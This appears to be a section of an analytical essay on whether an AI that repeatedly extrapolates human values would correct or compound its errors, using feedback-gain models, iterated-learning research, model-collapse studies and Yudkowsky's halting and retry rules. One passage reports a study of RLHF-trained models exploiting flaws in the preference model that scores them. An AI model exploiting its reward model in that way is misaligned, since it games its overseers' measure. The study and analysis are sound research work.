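Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had language models play 1,238 characters who argued in private about subjects such as the retirement age and limits on farmers' water use. They based the characters on real responses to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Each character had a personal background, a conversational style and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression. Each had about six conversations and carried a summary of the earlier ones into the next.

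Another language model judged which values the characters expressed. The researchers counted a character as drifting if its values over all its conversations differed from those in its first two. The table gives the results by their strict standard, which required a character to lean clearly towards its assigned values. The last column shows the share of characters who ended up both traditional and survival-oriented, a combination assigned to 10.3% of them.

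| Model playing the characters | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Few characters drifted, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start, so the society's overall values ended up far from those in the survey it came from. The share of characters with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, depending on the model.

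This matters for designs such as Hibbard's, in which models of people rate possible futures. If the models misrepresent people in the same way at every run, the answers may be consistent but wrong. Describing each person in more detail may not solve this. In a smaller test with 82 characters, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country and religion and left only the assigned values. The share of GPT-4o's characters that expressed those values at the start rose to 71%.

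The low drift figures are weak evidence that people's values would be equally stable. Six short conversations are a tiny part of a life, and nothing in the simulation acted on what the characters wanted, so they never experienced the consequences. The measure may also miss some late changes, because the full record of conversations includes the first two. Agreement between the AI judge and human judges was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

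### From these results to the gain

The gain of a re-extrapolation loop depends on how far people move for each unit of change in the AI's answer and how far the next answer moves for each unit of change in people. The face experiment gives a rough figure for both. The network's answers were 15.3 points too high, and people who worked with it moved by 6.4 points on average and 11.5 points by the end. They therefore moved 0.42 to 0.75 points for each point of the network's bias. The network had itself amplified a bias of 3.1 points about fivefold, to 15.3.

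Together, these figures imply a gain between 2 and 4, so the bias would grow until the network called nearly every set of faces sad. With the same people, a network that copied their bias without exaggerating it, as this one did when its training data were almost all correct, would have a gain between 0.42 and 0.75, and the loop would settle. The dot experiment suggests a weaker response, since people moved only about 0.08 points for each point of the program's bias.

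Nobody trained a second network on the people the first had influenced, so these gains are guesses about a loop that ran only once. They also come from sessions of quick judgements. If half of an effect wore off every year, about a millionth of it would remain after twenty years, but continued use of the AI could renew the effect every day. A follow-up after two weeks can't show which case is closer to the truth.

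In most of the experiments, people moved towards what the AI told them, which suggests that the gain is positive. But the experiments tested only the effect of what an AI says. An AI that acts on people's values also changes their surroundings, and people may turn against the results, as the town's residents did when new bus lanes caused traffic jams. That would make the gain negative, and a study of conversations would not detect it.

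None of these studies measures the gain of an extrapolated answer, which is how much people's considered values would differ if they had lived under a different earlier answer. Measuring it would require running the same extrapolator on at least two similar populations that had lived under different answers, such as two towns that had given buses and bicycles different shares of road space for several years. Until someone builds an extrapolator, randomly chosen residents of each town could take its place, given good information and several weeks to deliberate. Their conclusions would be closer to volition than the quick ratings in these experiments.

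## Whether repeated runs correct earlier errors or compound them

Goertzel hoped that later extrapolations would correct the errors of earlier ones, but a later run extrapolates from the values of people who have lived with those errors. Whether an error fades depends on the gain, meaning how strongly one run's result affects the next, and on whether the extrapolator repeats the error.

### One-off, repeated and random errors

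In the one-number model, v(n) is how many hours a week people would want to spend with machines:

v(n+1) = 10 + s v(n)

Suppose the AI reads people just after a terrible accident with a machine, and its answer is wrong by e hours. People live with that answer, which shifts what they would want by s × e. Even if every later reading is accurate, the error after k more runs is s^k × e. After five runs, 3% of the error remains if s = 0.5, and 59% if s = 0.9. Five runs take a century if they are twenty years apart.

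If the fault lies in the extrapolator, every run may make the same error. For example, Atif and colleagues gave some of their simulated characters a balanced position between survival and self-expression, but after repeated conversations the AI judge often rated these characters as survival-oriented. An extrapolator built on such models could lean the same way every time. Each new error then arrives before the old ones have faded, and they add up to

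e + s e + s² e + … = e/(1 − s)

Errors can also be random, for example if each run samples different people, and random errors partly cancel. If σ is the standard deviation (typical size) of one run's error, the standard deviation of the accumulated error settles at σ/√(1 − s²).

| Gain s | One-off error left after five runs | Same error e in every run | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3%, in the opposite direction | settles at 0.67e | settle at 1.15σ |
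| 0.5 | 3% | settles at 2e | settle at 1.15σ |
| 0.9 | 59% | settles at 10e | settle at 2.3σ |
| 1 | 100% | grows by e every run | grow with the square root of the number of runs |

An AI that ran the extrapolation once and kept the answer would still have an error of e. Re-running therefore reduces a one-off error whenever the gain s is between −1 and 1. It makes a repeated error larger if s is positive and smaller if s is negative, because people then push back against the mistake.

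An inspector could easily miss most of a repeated error. At s = 0.9, the answer ends up 10e too high, but people's values have also moved by 9e after generations of living with inflated answers. If the inspector compared the answer with what people then alive would want, the discrepancy would be only e.

Repetition works better when the standard of correctness stays fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how a language model trained with RLHF can learn to exploit mistakes in the model of people's preferences that scores it. They ran four rounds of training, each time collecting new comparisons of the language model's latest answers from a larger preference model that stood in for human raters. The exploitation decreased and the larger model's scores rose, although the gains shrank after three rounds and a little exploitation remained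 after four. The larger model's preferences were fixed, so the language model could not change them. Human raters who had used the language model for years between rounds might have come to like its faults.

### Learners who teach other learners

A repeated error can be subtle, such as an assumption that the extrapolator uses to fill gaps in its evidence. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out how such assumptions affect a chain of learners in which each learns a language from the previous learner.

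Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing any sentences. They hear some sentences, use Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*, and pick a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. They then speak that language to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the chance of a learner speaking a given language equals its prior probability. Every learner applies the prior again, but only the first hears the sentences that started the chain.

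Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, illustrate how errors can compound with a hypothetical example about Quenya, one of J. R. R. Tolkien's invented languages. Someone spends a year teaching it to an English speaker, who then teaches another, and so on until they are teaching each other plain English. They also describe a 1932 experiment in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl, asked them to draw it from memory, and showed the drawing to the next person. After twenty rounds, the drawing was clearly a cat. In a later experiment, people reproduced 20 points scattered around a falling line. After nine rounds, the points followed a rising line, as they also did when the experiment started from a random scatter.

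A case with two beliefs shows how quickly the starting point can disappear. Suppose every learner's prior is 0.7 for belief A and 0.3 for belief B. Each learner sees one piece of evidence, which points to their teacher's belief 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

chance of A after evidence for A = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903

chance of A after evidence for B = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368

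A learner whose teacher holds B therefore adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. If the teacher holds A, the probability is 0.796. In a large population where everyone learns from a random member of the previous generation, the share p holding A follows

p(n+1) = 0.475 + 0.321 p(n)

This is the one-number model with different numbers and a gain of about 0.32. If everyone starts with B, the share with A rises from 0 to 0.475, 0.628 and 0.677, approaching 0.70. If everyone starts with A, it falls from 1 to 0.796, 0.731 and 0.710, approaching the same value. Better evidence slows the approach but doesn't change the endpoint. At 95% reliability, a population that starts with B takes 18 generations instead of four to come within 0.01 of 0.70.

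Learners who always choose the likelier belief can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose half of all evidence fits A and B equally well, and the rest is 95% reliable. About 95% of learners then end up believing A, by Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, whether the prior for A is 51% or 94%. This happens because everyone who sees uninformative evidence chooses A. Glickman and Sharot's face-reading network exaggerated its small bias for the same reason.

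### When an extrapolator would find its own assumptions

Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires every learner to have the same prior and to learn only from the previous generation. An AI that repeatedly extrapolated human values would come close to meeting these conditions if it started each run with the same assumptions about human nature, and if people took their values mainly from the world it had made.

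Suppose the AI's designers assume that people would, on reflection, prefer to live in small communities. The evidence from the first population is ambiguous, so the AI relies on the assumption and breaks up some cities. Children grow up in villages and have mixed feelings about them. In the next run, the AI interprets those feelings using the same assumption. After enough runs, the answer might reflect the designers far more than the people who were alive at the start.

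People's own inclinations would limit the AI's influence on them. Suppose people's prior for A is 0.3 and the AI's is 0.7, and each learns from the other through evidence that is 80% reliable. Without the AI, 30% of people would end up holding A. With it, the loop settles with 40% holding A and the AI reporting 60%, so the AI keeps overestimating how many people hold A.

New evidence can prevent this. If the extrapolator had ten independent reports about someone, each 80% reliable, and eight pointed to B, it would put the chance of A at less than 0.1% despite its prior. The reports have to be independent, though, rather than taken from the AI's last answer as they are in Qiu and colleagues' model.

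The AI must also carry the evidence forward. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, credit Beppu and Griffiths (2009) with showing that a chain of learners can learn as well as one person who saw all the evidence, provided each learner gets some new evidence and passes on their full beliefs, including how uncertain they are. Prystawski and colleagues then limited how much each learner could pass on. Their simulated learners estimated the probabilities of three outcomes, with one new observation per generation. When learners could send less than about seven bits, later generations did worse than the first and never recovered. With slightly more, later generations often improved for a while and then stopped. Above ten bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication.

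Sending two or three bits was worse than sending none. A poor message can leave the next learner with a confident but wrong starting belief, which takes more evidence to overcome than ignorance does. A run that passed on only its final answer might do similar harm. The next run would also need the evidence behind that answer, how uncertain it was, and which people had already been influenced when the AI read their values.

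### How often to run, and how far to move

Running the extrapolation more often doesn't change where a repeated error settles, but it can reduce the effect of random errors. With s = 0.9 again, if people adjust fully to each answer before the next run, random errors eventually shift what they want by about 2.1σ. If people have moved only a tenth of the way by the next run, the shift is about 0.6σ, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel before people have fully adjusted to them.

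This benefit depends on the errors being independent, which is less likely when runs are close together. Two runs a month apart would probably use the same software and survey the public in the same mood. Frequent runs also never show the AI how people respond after they've had time to get used to something.

Longer intervals between runs let people settle, but waiting can take many more rounds overall. Brown and colleagues show that a company that retrains its model every round comes within a distance δ of a stable point in a number of rounds roughly proportional to log(1/δ). If the company waits for people to settle each time, the number of rounds they guarantee is proportional to the square of that logarithm. For an accuracy of one part in a million, the two figures are about 14 and 190 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Waiting may not work at all if people's present state affects their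 next one strongly enough, because they can then alternate between two states forever, even if the model never changes.

The AI could instead keep the same interval but move only part of the way to each new answer. Suppose it moves a quarter of the way, with s = 0.9. One mistaken reading then shifts its policy by 0.25e instead of e, and five runs later 0.22e remains instead of 0.59e. But the error fades more slowly, and from the eighteenth run onwards more of it remains than if the AI had moved all the way. Summed over all runs, the error is 10e in both cases.

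Moving cautiously also slows the repair of mistakes already in the policy. After five accurate readings, 88% of such a mistake would remain, compared with 59% if the AI had moved all the way each time. Small steps therefore suit a policy that is roughly right, but they would prolong the harm if the AI's first answer had led it to abolish something people badly needed.

### Keeping the first population as an anchor

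An AI could limit drift by keeping its reading of the original population and giving it some weight in every later answer. Research on AI models trained on the output of earlier models offers some support. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that such chains can gradually lose the original data, which is called *model collapse*. In the simple statistical models of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the previous round's. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of that number, as random errors do at a gain of 1. If new data are added to the old instead, the squared error stays below a fairly small constant.

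In the one-number model, let a be the first population's answer and w the weight it keeps:

v(n+1) = (1 − w)(10 + s v(n)) + w a

At s = 1, the answer would rise by 10 hours every run without an anchor. With an anchor weight of w = 0.25, the answer never rises more than 30 hours above the first one. At s = 1.2, the answers would diverge without an anchor, but any weight above one-sixth makes them converge.

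But the anchor keeps the first population's mistakes as well as its values. The table compares the effects at s = 0.9.

| | No anchor | Anchor with a weight of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the first answer | fades to nothing | 77% remains for ever |
| Same error e in every run, including the first | 10e | 3.1e |
| Random errors in later runs | 2.3σ | 1.0σ |

The anchor also resists good changes. Suppose people learn something true about machines that raises the constant in the model from 10 to 11. Without an anchor, the answer would rise from 100 hours to 110, but with the anchor set at 100, it rises only to 102.3. The anchor blocks 77% of the improvement, just as it preserves 77% of the original mistake, because the formula treats discoveries and errors the same way.

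Chazelle and Wang describe another way to preserve a starting belief, by giving each learner slightly more evidence than the one before. The amount needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of learners. This method too would preserve the starting belief whether it was right or wrong.

The AI could improve this method by storing the first population's data as well as the first answer. Later, it could apply its latest extrapolator to both the stored population and the living one. If the new extrapolator gave a different answer for the stored population, the AI could correct the anchor, since the stored data would not have changed. Any remaining difference between the two populations' answers would come from changes in people, or from faults in how the extrapolator read one of the populations. This would correct misreadings of the first population, but not mistakes that those people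 would have kept even after long reflection. It would also require detailed models of billions of people, and later extrapolators could not recover anything that was not recorded at first.

Wolf and colleagues found a similar trade-off between robustness and flexibility. Keeping the preference data from every round worked far better than using only the latest round's data. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was robust but limited how much it could improve, while models that continued from later versions often failed to recover from early mistakes. With real people, whose tastes change, some of the old data would be out of date.

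### Running from several starting points

Averaging nine independent extrapolations of the same population would cut the typical random error to a third, but it would not reduce an error that all nine shared. Simulations that started from different populations could also reveal several attractors, which a single series of runs would miss.

Agreement between different starting points is weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-belief example, a population that starts with A and one that starts with B both end at 70%, but only because the learners' prior is 0.7. To find out whether an answer came from people or from the extrapolator, the designers would need to change the extrapolator's assumptions. If they lowered the prior to 0.4 and the final share fell to 40%, the result would reflect their choice of prior. If the answer barely moved, it probably came from the evidence people provided.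 Most of this testing would have to use simulated people, since humanity can live through only one series of answers.

### Halting when the answer is too uncertain

Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way once spread and muddle grew too high, rather than force an answer. He thought that a population's volition might still be predictable when an individual's was not. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something.

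This rule protects against uncertainty that the AI knows about, but not against a repeated error, which can leave the AI confident and wrong on every run. It can also miss the effects of old random errors, because the AI may predict people's volition very well even though past errors have made them who they are. At s = 0.9, accumulated random error exceeds twice the error of a single run on the seventh run. To halt at that point, the AI would have to keep a running total of the uncertainty from earlier runs. If the AI had made people more alike, they would also be easier to predict, so its own influence could keep the rule from ever applying.

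Halting would also do more harm as time passed. Stopping a project before launch does little harm, but people who had relied on an AI for fifty years might depend on it for food and medicine. They would still be living with the results of its last answer, and any programmer it called would have great power over what came next. It would be safer to suspend only the uncertain question and keep running the existing services that did not depend on the answer.

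### Running it again because the answer was unwelcome

Programmers might also want to run the extrapolation again because they dislike the result. Yudkowsky thought they should be allowed "at least three tries", as long as they abandoned a failed attempt instead of adjusting it. If everyone's extrapolated volition proved unusable, they might extrapolate an idealised generic human instead, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. But he warned against trying sixteen options to find a good one. He thought a failed first attempt would mean the programmers had demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy.

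He measured the danger in bits of influence over the future. Choosing among k options takes log₂ k bits, so three tries give the programmers about 1.6 bits and sixteen give them 4. The number of bits shows how much of the result could come from the programmers rather than from humanity, but not how much the choice matters, since three tries might return nearly the same answer.

Selection can also turn random errors into a systematic one. Suppose each try has an independent random error that follows a bell curve, and the programmers always keep the answer they like best. On average, their favorite of three tries lies 0.85σ in the direction they prefer, and their favorite of sixteen lies 1.77σ in that direction. A re-extrapolating system would let them select this way at every run. At s = 0.9, choosing from three tries each time would eventually push the answers about 8.5σ in their preferred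 direction, compared with a typical random error of 2.3σ if they accepted the first answer each time. Over twenty runs, they would have picked one of about 3.5 billion possible sequences, which amounts to about 32 bits of selection. A limit of three tries would therefore have to cover the whole series of runs, not each run separately.

Yudkowsky let the extrapolator itself make a small search. It could extrapolate far enough for people's wishes to agree, and if that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation. It could look only for coherence, and it had to accept the first adequate result or report failure if both attempts failed. These rules keep anyone's opinion of the answer out of the search, although a Last Judge would still check the answer at the end.

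A judge who can only accept or reject has much more influence when consulted repeatedly than when consulted once. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained models on their own output after filtering it through a separate "verifier", which could only accept examples or reject them as implausible. An image model that started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 rounds, while the same model without a verifier deteriorated badly. But in the linear model they analysed, retraining eventually converges on the verifier's own estimate, so the early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. Making the verifier stricter or more lenient changes only how quickly this happens.

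A panel that reviewed every extrapolation could have the same effect, even if its members wrote no part of the answers. To limit this, the project could write down before each run which faults would justify another, such as a programming error or a failure to reach coherence. It would then need to look for those faults just as carefully when the panel liked the answer, because otherwise errors that pleased the panel would go uncorrected.
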